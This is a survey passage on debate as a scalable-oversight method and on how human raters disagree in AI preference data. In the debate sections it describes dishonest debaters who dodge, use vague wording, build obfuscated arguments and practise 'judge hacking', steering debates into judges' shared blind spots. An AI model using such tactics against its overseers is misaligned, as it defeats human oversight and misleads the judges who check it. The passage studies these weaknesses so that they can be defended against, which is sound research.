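*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little such a judge has to read. In one of its protocols, Alice writes down the outcome of every step of a computation, and Bob either accepts the record or gives the address of one faulty step. The judge reads the address, the outcome of that step and the two values that went into it. With a million steps, the address is 20 binary digits long, so the judge reads a total of 23 digits. The paper proves that if an efficient debate can settle a problem, the judge need only read a number of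 digits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. For a question a million digits long, it puts the figure at around 20, which is about the minimum when the answer depends on every digit. Some problems will need a few times more. For example, if checking the original debate would take a trillion steps, the address alone has 40 digits.

Reading a digit is much easier than forming a judgement, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not settle how many questions about human values a debate would need. Because the check is so short, a judge who gets the one disputed step wrong decides the whole debate wrongly.

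The theory needs a second debater because nobody has a precise mathematical definition of human judgement. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single prover can convince a verifier of any true claim in PSPACE, but his proof requires such a definition of the right answer. Theorists therefore treat people as a *black box*, which answers questions without revealing how it works. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that Shamir's result is false for computations that consult a black box, and that competition between two provers can compensate for this.

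### Judges who answer at random

The 2023 paper also dropped the assumption of a faultless judge. In *doubly-efficient debate*, a person answers each yes-or-no question at random and independently, with a fixed probability of saying yes to that question. The honest debater, too, is limited to polynomial time, while the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

The two debaters, Alice and Bob, start from a written plan that people could in principle carry out themselves, using human judgement at some steps. Alice carries out the plan, and whenever it calls for a human judgement, she states the probability that a person would say yes. A random number that neither debater controls then selects yes with that probability and no otherwise. Bob can stop her at any step. If he does, the judge puts that one question to many people and compares their answers with the probability Alice gave.

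Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The researcher plans to collect the published studies, leave out any with a clear methodological flaw and analyse the rest. Alice leaves one study out and says that three people in four would find it flawed. Bob objects, so human raters judge whether the study is flawed. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

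The protocol therefore still works when people disagree, because the debaters only have to predict how the answers will divide. But it doesn't protect against a shared mistake. If the study is sound but three quarters of people think it is flawed, Alice still wins by saying three quarters, because the model defines the right answer as whatever the plan would produce with people as they are.

The guarantee also depends on how sensitive the plan's result is to small changes in the human answers. Suppose a plan accepts a contract only if 100 clauses each pass a human check. If each clause passes 99% of the time, the contract passes 36.6% of the time. If each clause passes 98% of the time, the contract passes 13.3% of the time. A change of one percentage point in the human answers therefore changes the result by 23 points. In the theorem, K is the largest such multiplier, which is at least 23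 here. The number of human answers needed grows with K², but it doesn't grow with the length of the plan if K stays the same.

That number can still be enormous. With the paper's constants, a plan with K = 1 would need about 20 million human answers to the disputed question, because the judge has to detect an error of a sixth of a percentage point in Alice's estimate. The theorem describes how the number of answers grows and is not a practical estimate of how many are needed.

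### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. The debates were about tricky physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. Two debaters who understood the physics argued before a judge who did not, one defending the right answer and the other a worse one. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Early debates did not work reliably, even with very capable judges who spent about an hour on them.

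Dishonest debaters dodged questions and changed the subject, so the researchers made each round focus on a single claim. Dishonest debaters then used vague wording and decided later what they had meant. The researchers responded with *cross-examination*, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy does not know which claim the debate went on to examine, so it cannot tailor its answer. Questioning an earlier copy is easy with AI systems but harder with people, so the researchers approximated it with teams of two.

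One problem that these repairs did not solve is the *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater can locate. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build one. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but when the honest one is asked which step is at fault, it can only say that any particular step is probably fine.

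Their simplified example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors. It picks some number X and says that there is no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which would be able to factor RSA-2048, which is extremely hard. The honest debater has a sound proof that a certain test identifies numbers with factors, but the dishonest one can reply that this proof also contains an error somewhere. The judge then sees each debater insist that the other's argument has a flaw without being able to locate it. Spot checks help very little, because all the steps in the honest argument and almost all the steps in the dishonest one are correct.

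Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than checking the proof, and so wouldn't be fooled by this example. They were more worried that they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and that these looked like honest arguments. To construct one, they would pick a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if it were wrong, then repeat the process. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten such claims are all true is only about one in a thousand, but neither debater knows which ones are false.

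Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that people could check. For a large piece of software, that would mean explaining how and why every part works, which gives up much of the saving that made debate attractive. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, found a way to keep the splitting. Each round has three moves:

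1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one of Bob's probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim.

Bob now wins if Alice can't find fault with his probabilities, even if he hasn't found the flaw. For example, he could give each of the two claims about RSA-2048 a probability of 50%, and Alice could not show that either number was too low without knowing the factors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always produce probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth, using not much more computing power than she does. He therefore wins against a dishonest Alice on average over many questions, provided he adapts to her particular strategy.

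Bob can use the same method against some correct arguments. If an argument needs many steps to all be true, he can make the conclusion look unlikely by slightly lowering the probability of each. An honest Alice is certain to win only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not change the conclusion. Without stability, a true claim may fail but a false one still will not succeed, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that stability matters for usefulness and not for safety. They suggest making arguments stable by gathering many pieces of evidence and taking a vote. Safety then depends on the pieces being independent, which the protocol cannot check.

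*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, with a guarantee for each individual question. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, she must have misrepresented at least 17 of those 66, so Bob can pick one at random and have about a one-in-four chance of catching her. If she says that only 50 papers support the claim, misrepresenting a single paper could change the result. Bob can then object that the argument is too sensitive, and she loses at once.

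Splitting several times in a row lowers the chance of catching her. If the chance is one in four at each round, it falls to about one in a thousand after five rounds, so Bob would need about 3,100 repetitions to have a 95% chance of doing so. That is still far fewer than the 9.5 billion papers' worth of claims at the bottom of the tree. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do fundamentally better.

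The proof assumes that every human answer is fixed and correct. If the judge made random errors on 1% of the final questions, an honest Alice would lose about 31 of the 3,100 repetitions, and a single loss would no longer show that she had lied. Asking each final question several times would remove most of these random errors, but not systematic ones.

### An allowance for systematic error

The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate listed as an open problem whether debate could work when people answer some questions incorrectly. Irving proposed a partial answer in a May 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*.

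Irving starts from a labor-intensive procedure that asks people a great many small questions. It would produce a safe answer if someone ran it in full and people made no mistakes, or only random ones. Debate is a shortcut through this procedure. Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which. Defining this fraction requires a distribution μ that specifies how often each question comes up.

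The protocol lets Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, corrupt some of the answers. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of the questions, measured by μ. If the debate consults people on a marked question, Bob can replace their answer with any answer he likes. If Alice can win even so, her argument does not depend on any particular small set of answers, so it still holds wherever people's real mistakes are. When both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when such an argument exists.

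The choice of μ matters a lot. Suppose people get 100 out of 10,000 ordinary questions wrong, or 1%. Training rewards debaters for winning, so they might learn to end every debate on one of those 100 questions. The judge would then be wrong in every debate, even though people still err on only 1% of ordinary questions.

If μ describes ordinary questions and ε is 1%, Bob can mark all 100 bad questions and stop a dishonest Alice from using them. But he can also mark any other 1% of questions. If questions about maritime insurance make up less than 1%, he can overrule all of them, and Alice cannot win a debate that rests on them even when she is right. Wei Dai raised this problem in a comment on Irving's post, using the example of whether a computer program will ever stop. The questions that bear on any one program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs, so Bob could change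 every relevant answer.

If μ instead describes the questions on which debates actually end, Bob can overrule only one in 100 of them while the judge gets all 100 wrong, so the assumption about human error fails. Irving notes that developers can always determine this second distribution from the trained debaters' behaviour, but may not know the distribution of ordinary questions. With either distribution, the error rate remains an assumption.

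A rule that sorts every possible question is also far too large for Bob to write down. Irving suggested freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. The judge's side can ask Cliff whether he would reject a given question, resetting him each time so that he can't adapt, and can test him on a sample from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many. Cliff would have to work out a lot in advance, and Irving was not sure how to avoid that.

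Wei Dai's other objection was that nobody can measure ε, because many of the questions on which developers would want human judgement have no independent source of correct answers. Irving replied that in some cases larger teams with more expertise and more time will give more accurate answers, and the gap between their answers and ordinary ones gives some information about ε. Otherwise, he suggested, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task and then lower it slightly, which he admitted "isn't amazing".

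The first reply gives at best a lower bound on human error, because it misses any mistake that the expert team also makes. The second measures how much error the system has the resources to guard against, which may be more or less than people actually make. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes modelling human judgement with signal detection theory, a method from psychology that separates a person's general leaning towards one answer from their ability to tell two cases apart. That would describe the errors in more detail, but estimating the two quantities normally requires cases with known answers.

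In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) count errors only among the answers to questions that a procedure itself asks. They assume that the procedure's result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of those answers are wrong. This assumption lets them remove the second debater, which they see as an advantage because debate requires two equally able systems, one of which tells the truth. The verifier spot-checks a number of answers roughly proportional to 1/ε. To make a procedure this robust, they suggest rewording questions, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Neither would help with a systematic error that survives rewording.

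Plans for using debate in practice also rely on the assumption about human error. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use, for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. One key assumption is that human answers, or a model's imitation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions people have to judge, which are the second of Irving's two distributions. Buhl and colleagues chose a subject where they expected people to have less systematic bias, and a setting where a small share of bad outputs could do only limited damage. Their argument also requires a solution to obfuscated arguments and training that gets close to perfect play. They did not think that anyone could yet make a strong safety argument along these lines.

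### Judge hacking and juries

The debaters who steered every question into the bad 1% were *judge hacking*, which means winning by moving the argument to where the judge errs instead of by being right. In a talk given in Cambridge, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argued that debate is open to judge hacking whenever judges make systematic errors. Splitting questions makes debate efficient, but it also makes judge hacking easier, because each split gives a debater some influence over where the argument goes next. High accuracy therefore offers little protection if the judge's remaining mistakes are predictable.

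Voudouris proposed a partial remedy called *debate-by-jury*, in which several people judge the same debate. The case for juries goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose five judges decide independently and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is then right 83.7% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 31.7% of the time, less often than any single judge.

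Independence is the harder condition to meet. Suppose each judge has a 90% chance of being right on three quarters of questions, but only a 10% chance on the remaining quarter, where all the judges share a blind spot. Each judge is still right 70% of the time on average.

| Number of judges | Independent, each right 70% of the time | Independent, each right 40% of the time | Shared blind spot, each right 70% of the time on average |
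|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 31.7% | 74.6% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% | 75.0% |

No jury drawn from the last group can be right more than 75% of the time, however large it is. Because its members share a blind spot, even their unanimous verdicts are correct only 75% of the time. By comparison, a unanimous verdict from five independent judges who are each right 70% of the time is correct 98.6% of the time.

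These figures assume that questions arrive at random. If a debater can steer every debate into the blind spot, a single judge will be right 10% of the time and a jury of five 0.9% of the time. This is the amplification that Voudouris warned about. A jury helps most when its members have different blind spots, because a debater then can't exploit one that they all share. This depends more on which judges are chosen than on the size of the jury.

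In another comment on Irving's post, Roger Dearnaley argued that the theory needs a much richer account of human error. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired or hurried, and these mistakes tend to be scattered. Manipulation, such as flattery, produces mistakes in a direction the manipulator can predict. A jury would correct many of the scattered mistakes but few of those caused by manipulation, and a single number such as ε does not distinguish between them.

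### When two honest judges disagree

So far, this section has assumed that a judge who disagrees with the right answer is mistaken. Now suppose a town is deciding whether to close its high street to cars. Two judges accept the debaters' figures for lost trade and prevented accidents, but one thinks the closure is worth it and the other does not.

Prover-estimator debate and the protocol of Li and colleagues assume that every final question has a fixed answer. If the town appoints either judge alone, the theorems apply and honest debaters will report what follows from that judge's values, but the two judges' values lead to opposite answers. If the judges take turns, there is no fixed answer and the proofs no longer hold.

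Doubly-efficient debate can represent the disagreement as a probability, but its guarantee covers only plans that end in yes more than two thirds of the time or less than one third. If 55% of residents favour the closure and the plan asks one of them at random, it will end in yes 55% of the time, so the theorem does not apply. If the plan asks 101 residents and follows the majority, it will end in yes about 84% of the time, and the theorem applies. The debate then establishes what most residents would say, but whoever wrote the plan chose to let the majority decide.

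Irving's ε does not apply to this case, because counting errors requires a correct answer. If the minority is counted as wrong, the error rate on this question is 45%, and a larger jury would make the majority's answer more likely to win.

Debate with a changing judge is also related to voting theory. Suppose both debaters choose their answers at the same time, a randomly chosen person judges, and no further argument can change anyone's mind. The chance that one answer beats another is then the share of people who prefer it. This is the same game as in Nash learning, so perfectly trained debaters would play a maximal lottery, and minorities would lack protection just as they do in Nash learning.

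One response is that debate should aim at the opinions people would hold after reflection, rather than their immediate ones. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell roughly define human values as whatever makes people choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection", with differences between groups taken into account. On this view, debate helps by showing the judge considerations that a quick choice would have missed. For example, someone who opposes closing the street may not have heard how many accidents it would prevent. If most disagreements are like this, judges who hear good debates should agree more, and the theorems' fixed answer could represent what people would say after enough reflection.

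But people may not come to agree by reflecting on their beliefs. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists*, a summary of the paper, acknowledges that some of people's ethical beliefs turn out to be inconsistent on reflection. Suppose two people each believe that animal suffering matters a great deal, that eating meat is fine, and that nobody should cause serious harm for a small pleasure. Both notice that these beliefs conflict if producing the meat causes serious suffering. One stops eating meat, and the other decides that animal suffering matters less than it seemed. Each now has a consistent view, and they disagree more than they did at the start. The order in which a debate presents the arguments could affect which belief a person gives up. Dearnaley similarly asked whether AI systems' research into human values has one stable end point or several, and how anyone would choose among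 them.

Irving and colleagues conceded in 2018 that a reader might believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They suggested asking judges for their opinion after each statement. If the opinion keeps swinging between sides until the end, the debate is not working. This test would show whether each judge's opinion settles, but two judges could settle on opposite answers. The definition includes an instruction to take differences between groups into account, but no rule for choosing between the two answers.

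## Records of how raters disagree with each other and with themselves

The practical importance of the theorems on preference learning depends on how often raters disagree, and why. Developers have reported agreement rates since the early RLHF language models. Ouyang and colleagues found in 2022 that the raters who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, and that a separate group who supplied no training data agreed on about 77%. In the same year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the company's researchers and its raters agreed about 63% of the time on average. The researchers had mostly let the raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

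These rates look higher than they are, because two people who choose between two answers by tossing coins will agree half the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. If chance agreement is 50%, the rates of 77%, 73% and 63% become kappas of 0.54, 0.46 and 0.26. The correction is larger when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two moderators each approve 90% of messages. They would agree 82% of the time by chance, so a raw agreement of 85% gives a kappa of 0.17.

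We can't tell from either number why raters disagree. We would see 73% agreement if every rater picked the more popular answer 84% of the time on every pair, perhaps because they occasionally made mistakes. We would also see it if everyone agreed on 46% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, with each person certain of their choice. To tell these cases apart, researchers need several people to rate each pair, and some of them to rate the same pair more than once.

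### Sources of disagreement

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into the material (such as an ambiguous sentence), the task (unclear instructions or a confusing screen) and the raters (their backgrounds, preferences and mistakes). These sources can combine, as when people from different groups read the same ambiguous sentence in different ways.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for such causes in two collections of ratings, based mainly on requests from real users. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and said whether the better one was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between a rater's two scores as a preference. They counted a pair as divided if raters favoured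 different answers and at least one of them felt strongly. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divided, and 11% of all pairs had strong preferences on both sides. In HelpSteer2, the figures were 24% and 15%.

The two collections had kappas of 0.27 and 0.39, on a version of the measure that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Developers who used the public data could not have seen most of this disagreement, because both collections had originally published only the combined ratings and HelpSteer2 had left out the examples with the most disagreement.

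Three of the researchers then read 50 divided pairs from each collection and recorded what might have divided the raters. They could record several causes for one pair, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The table leaves out some of the rarer causes.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
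| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Most of these are matters of taste. Ambiguity accounts for about a fifth of the divided pairs. For example, when a user asked the AI to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one answer introduced itself as a server and the other displayed a command prompt. The last row concerns reliability. Some raters may have missed a factual error that others noticed, or thought it mattered less.

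The table has no row for carelessness, which this method could hardly have detected. Almost any two answers differ in length or format, so a rater who clicked at random could look like one who prefers short answers. The researchers' own labels agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater error, but their evidence establishes only the weaker claim that reasonable people could have divided over these answers.

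This table lists length as a taste, but it is also a known rater bias. Individuals differ in how much detail they want, and raters as a group may also lean towards long answers even when the extra length adds nothing.

### Disagreement across countries

Few of the requests in those collections concerned politics or morality. To study conflicts over values, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In late 2023 they asked each person to hold six conversations with AI models: two about anything, two about the participant's values, and two about something controversial where the participant lived. Up to four models, drawn from a set of 21, answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant could not see.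 The conversation then continued with the top-rated model, which gave two answers at each turn.

In a survey before the conversations, most participants agreed that an AI model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether it should reflect their own values. The average score for that was 54, and scores varied widely.

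Participants from different places also preferred different models. One Google model ranked four places lower among people in the US than among participants as a whole, and a model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among people in Africa. In the sample designed to represent the US population, the most popular model won 45% of the time when it was one of the four on offer. Chance alone would give 25%, but people still preferred another model more than half the time.

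Because participants wrote their own questions, two people rarely rated the same answer to the same question. Kirk and colleagues found only 40 cases where this happened, and the highest and lowest scores in each case were 35.4 points apart on average. Three people who asked whether God exists received the one-word answer "yes" and scored it 71, 17 and 17. But many of the 40 cases were greetings, and three people scored one greeting 24, 100 and 1.

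Some of this gap may reflect how people use a slider. A generous rater and a harsh one can give very different scores to an answer they like equally, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate differences in slider use from differences in preference. Comparisons between answers largely avoid this problem, because a generous rater will score both highly. The researchers also found that features such as length, formatting and refusals explained only about 6% of the variation in scores. PRISM therefore documents a great deal of disagreement but does not show how much of it comes from values, ambiguity or carelessness.

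AI developers have also surveyed the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. Participants agreed on most of the proposals, but they formed two groups that voted differently on some. OpenAI reported in 2025 that more than 1,000 people around the world largely agreed with its written rules for its models. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a study led by researchers at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models.

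The Meta result points to a problem with the design of rating tasks. If all the answers shown take a similar view, a rater who holds a different one cannot express it. Two raters with opposed values may then agree on which answer is better written, and their ratings will not show that their values differ.

### Who finds what harmful

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people in the US each rate the same 150 requests to an AI system for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale and a request for help with child trafficking marked the top. To create the set, the researchers had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, ranging from benign to clearly harmful, and picked mostly borderline ones. Raters disagreed, for example, about a question on which objects the academic literature most often mentions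 in cases of self-harm.

Because of this selection, PluriHarms cannot show how often people disagree about ordinary requests. It is more useful for comparing explanations of why scores vary. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3% of the variation in scores. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits. People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher harm scores on average, and people who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones.

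Raters' group memberships therefore do little to predict their scores, but their own earlier scores do help. Li, Mire and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-4.1, one rater's scores for 100 requests and asked it to predict that rater's scores for the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 points when it was given the average scores of all the raters instead. A rater's earlier scores would not improve the predictions in this way if people differed only through random mistakes.

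Part of what carried over may again be a rater's habit of using the high or low end of the scale. No rater scored the same request twice, so the data do not show how much of the remaining error comes from raters who would have answered differently on another day.

### When raters accept both answers

A forced comparison can also make people seem more divided than they are. For *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark AI answers as acceptable or not, without choosing between them. There were 107 questions with three answers each, and three people judged each question. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963. Either date can be right, depending on what one means by "Malaysia".

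Participants accepted more than one answer in 70% of cases. A standard comparison would have made them reject one of these answers, and the reward model would have been trained to score it lower. Two raters who make opposite choices may each find the other's choice acceptable.

The paper's main result is that 79% of the questions had at least two answers that were acceptable to two or more of the three participants judging them. Chua and colleagues call the extra answers a hidden consensus, which picking a single winner would discard. However, participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each decision had been an independent draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, at least two of three participants would accept an answer 72% of the time, and about 80% of questions would have at least two such answers. The 79% therefore follows from how lenient the participants were and doesn't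 show that they agreed about which answers deserved acceptance.

In a stricter test in the paper, all three judges accepted at least two answers on 21.5% of the questions. By the same calculation, independent draws would produce about 18%. The study's useful finding is that some of the disagreement in comparison data exists only because raters had to name a winner.

### Answers without opinions

All these studies compare different people and assume that each rater has a preference to record. Survey researchers have doubted that assumption since the 1960s. In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on three ideas from research on surveys and decision-making to argue that AI developers should doubt it too.

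A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people were asked the same political questions at different times, many people's answers were only weakly related. He concluded that many of them had no stable view and had answered anyway. Later researchers suggested that people do this to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can greatly change its results.

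A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people often choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Wording also affects answers. People respond differently to a treatment with a 90% survival rate than to one with a 10% death rate, although the two descriptions mean the same thing. On this view, people care about the considerations involved but have no fixed ranking of the options before they answer.

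*Measurement non-invariance* means that the same question measures different things in different people. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. They could disagree about which answer is more helpful even if they agree on which is more informative and which is more supportive.

Asking someone the same question twice can expose non-attitudes and constructed preferences, but not measurement non-invariance, because a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently. To detect this, researchers have to interview raters or compare how groups respond across many questions.

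These problems differ in how much they harm a reward model. Suppose that 30% of choices come from people with no opinion who pick at random, and that the other raters choose A 80% of the time. A then wins 71% of comparisons instead of 80%, and its lead on the Bradley–Terry scale shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90, but A still ranks first. Wording that pushes most people the same way is a systematic error and could reverse the ranking.

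Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some variability is informative. If a rater chooses A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. But the researchers worry that the usual methods would also treat a non-attitude, or a reaction to irrelevant wording, as a weak preference.

### The same rater, twice

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM and PluriHarms for pairs of ratings that one person had given to very similar material. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by 15 points or more, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

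In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, the question, answer and AI model were identical. The researchers read these pairs and classified them partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
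| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 (2%) | A reply that agreed with a political statement | 63, 85 |

In this scheme, a measurement artifact is a score that reflects confusion or inattention. The neutral reply about Kanye West is a case of constructed preference because the same reader might see it as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the next.

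PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so the researchers used seven pairs of similar requests to check whether raters agreed with themselves. They judged three of these pairs to be the same request in different words. On these three, a person's two scores differed by no more than 15 points in 70.8% of cases and by more than 30 in 16.7%. Differences of more than 30 points occurred in 5% of cases for two harmless questions about executives at the bank Goldman Sachs, and in 24% for two requests for help with raising a nuclear reactor's power while disabling its safety systems. One person scored one reactor request 100 and the other 0.

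In the other four pairs, the researchers thought one request was clearly worse, for example because it asked for a more graphic account of cruelty to a cat. In 7.9% of responses, the rater scored the milder request as more harmful by about 15 points or more. Someone who gave the milder cat story 100 and the graphic one 6 probably wasn't applying any settled standard of harm.

Some raters' scores varied more than others', but demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of this difference. Developers therefore couldn't solve the problem by recruiting from different groups.

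### How far the repeats support the argument

The 44 exact repeats cannot show how common inconsistency is, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for having scores at least 15 points apart. The 57% figure therefore applies to these cases, not to all ratings. Calculating a rate would also require the number of exact repeats with smaller gaps.

Kirk and colleagues had made a more representative check, using 44 other cases in PRISM where one person's question had drawn identical answers, usually from two models in the same family. The person's scores differed by a median of 1 point and an average of 5.8, and by no more than about 6 points in three quarters of the cases. Different people rating the same answer were 35.4 points apart on average, so on this evidence people agree with themselves far more than with others. The comparison somewhat overstates how consistent people are, because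 in nearly all these cases both copies were on the screen together.

The layout of the screen may also explain some of the large gaps. After the opening turn, PRISM participants scored two answers from the same model, which were sometimes identical, using a slider that started at 50. A participant who gave one copy 100 and ignored the other would have recorded scores of 100 and 50 without changing their mind. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the repeated ratings as coming from different occasions, but four of the nine exact repeats they print include a score of exactly 50. In one of these, a participant said thank you for some investment advice and scored the same reply at 100 and 50. An exchange that specific is more likely to have appeared twice on one screen than in two conversations.

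The classification adds little independent evidence. The researchers called a case a non-attitude if nobody could plausibly have a preference about it, so greetings were bound to qualify. All 18 greetings and similar exchanges did, and the researchers take this as support for their categories. Careless clicking would produce the same scores. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot observe what raters were thinking and that others might classify borderline cases differently. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, although ratings of that kind are the paper's main concern.

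The overall rates also need careful reading. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical answers, and in the rest the rater may have been responding to a real difference. An appendix uses the same similarity threshold but reports 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933 (54.9%), so it must be making a different comparison. The larger set may include different models' answers to the same question, since 8,011 opening questions with up to four answers each would produce at most about 48,000 pairs. Raters ought to score good and bad answers differently, so those pairs would not be evidence of inconsistency. The paper also reports that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, which fits the larger set much better than the smaller one.

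PluriHarms classes 35.7% of responses, 240 in all, as "inconsistent" across seven pairs, including four where Ghafouri and colleagues expected the scores to differ. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 came from raters who gave the worse request a clearly higher score, as the researchers thought they should.

The three reworded pairs are better evidence, though only one researcher judged them equivalent. One pair is about finding weaknesses in an app, and only one version includes the words "without exploiting them". Elsewhere the researchers treated a similar statement of good intentions as a reason to expect a lower score. The reactor pair is the most worrying. Its two versions averaged about 80 and 65, so differences between raters didn't cancel out. A model trained on these scores could learn to treat one phrasing of a dangerous request as safer than another.

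### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of the requests in PluriHarms. They used a different measure of inconsistency here, dividing how much a rater's scores varied among all the requests on one theme, such as privacy, by how much the same rater's scores varied among requests chosen at random. They classed raters with a high ratio as inconsistent. Raters in the more consistent half gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average.

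This ratio involves no repeated questions. A rater who thinks it harmless to ask how to lock a phone, but dangerous to ask how to track a stranger's, will score these two privacy requests very differently and look less consistent than a rater who gives both a 90. The measure may therefore classify raters as inconsistent because they draw distinctions, which could also help explain why the "consistent" raters seem stricter.

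The detailed results don't quite match the headline figure of 18.6% either. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and compared their majority verdicts with those of panels drawn from everyone. Using only the more consistent half of raters reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150. The filter also removed half of all the raters, rather than a few unreliable ones.

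Small panels also disagree by chance. If 60% of people consider a request harmful, two random panels of five will reach opposite verdicts 43% of the time. Repeated simulation averages out some of this, but when people are nearly evenly split on a request, the verdict can still change for reasons unrelated to consistency. The result shows that verdicts from small panels depend on who is on them. It gives no reason to think that the filtered verdicts are more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

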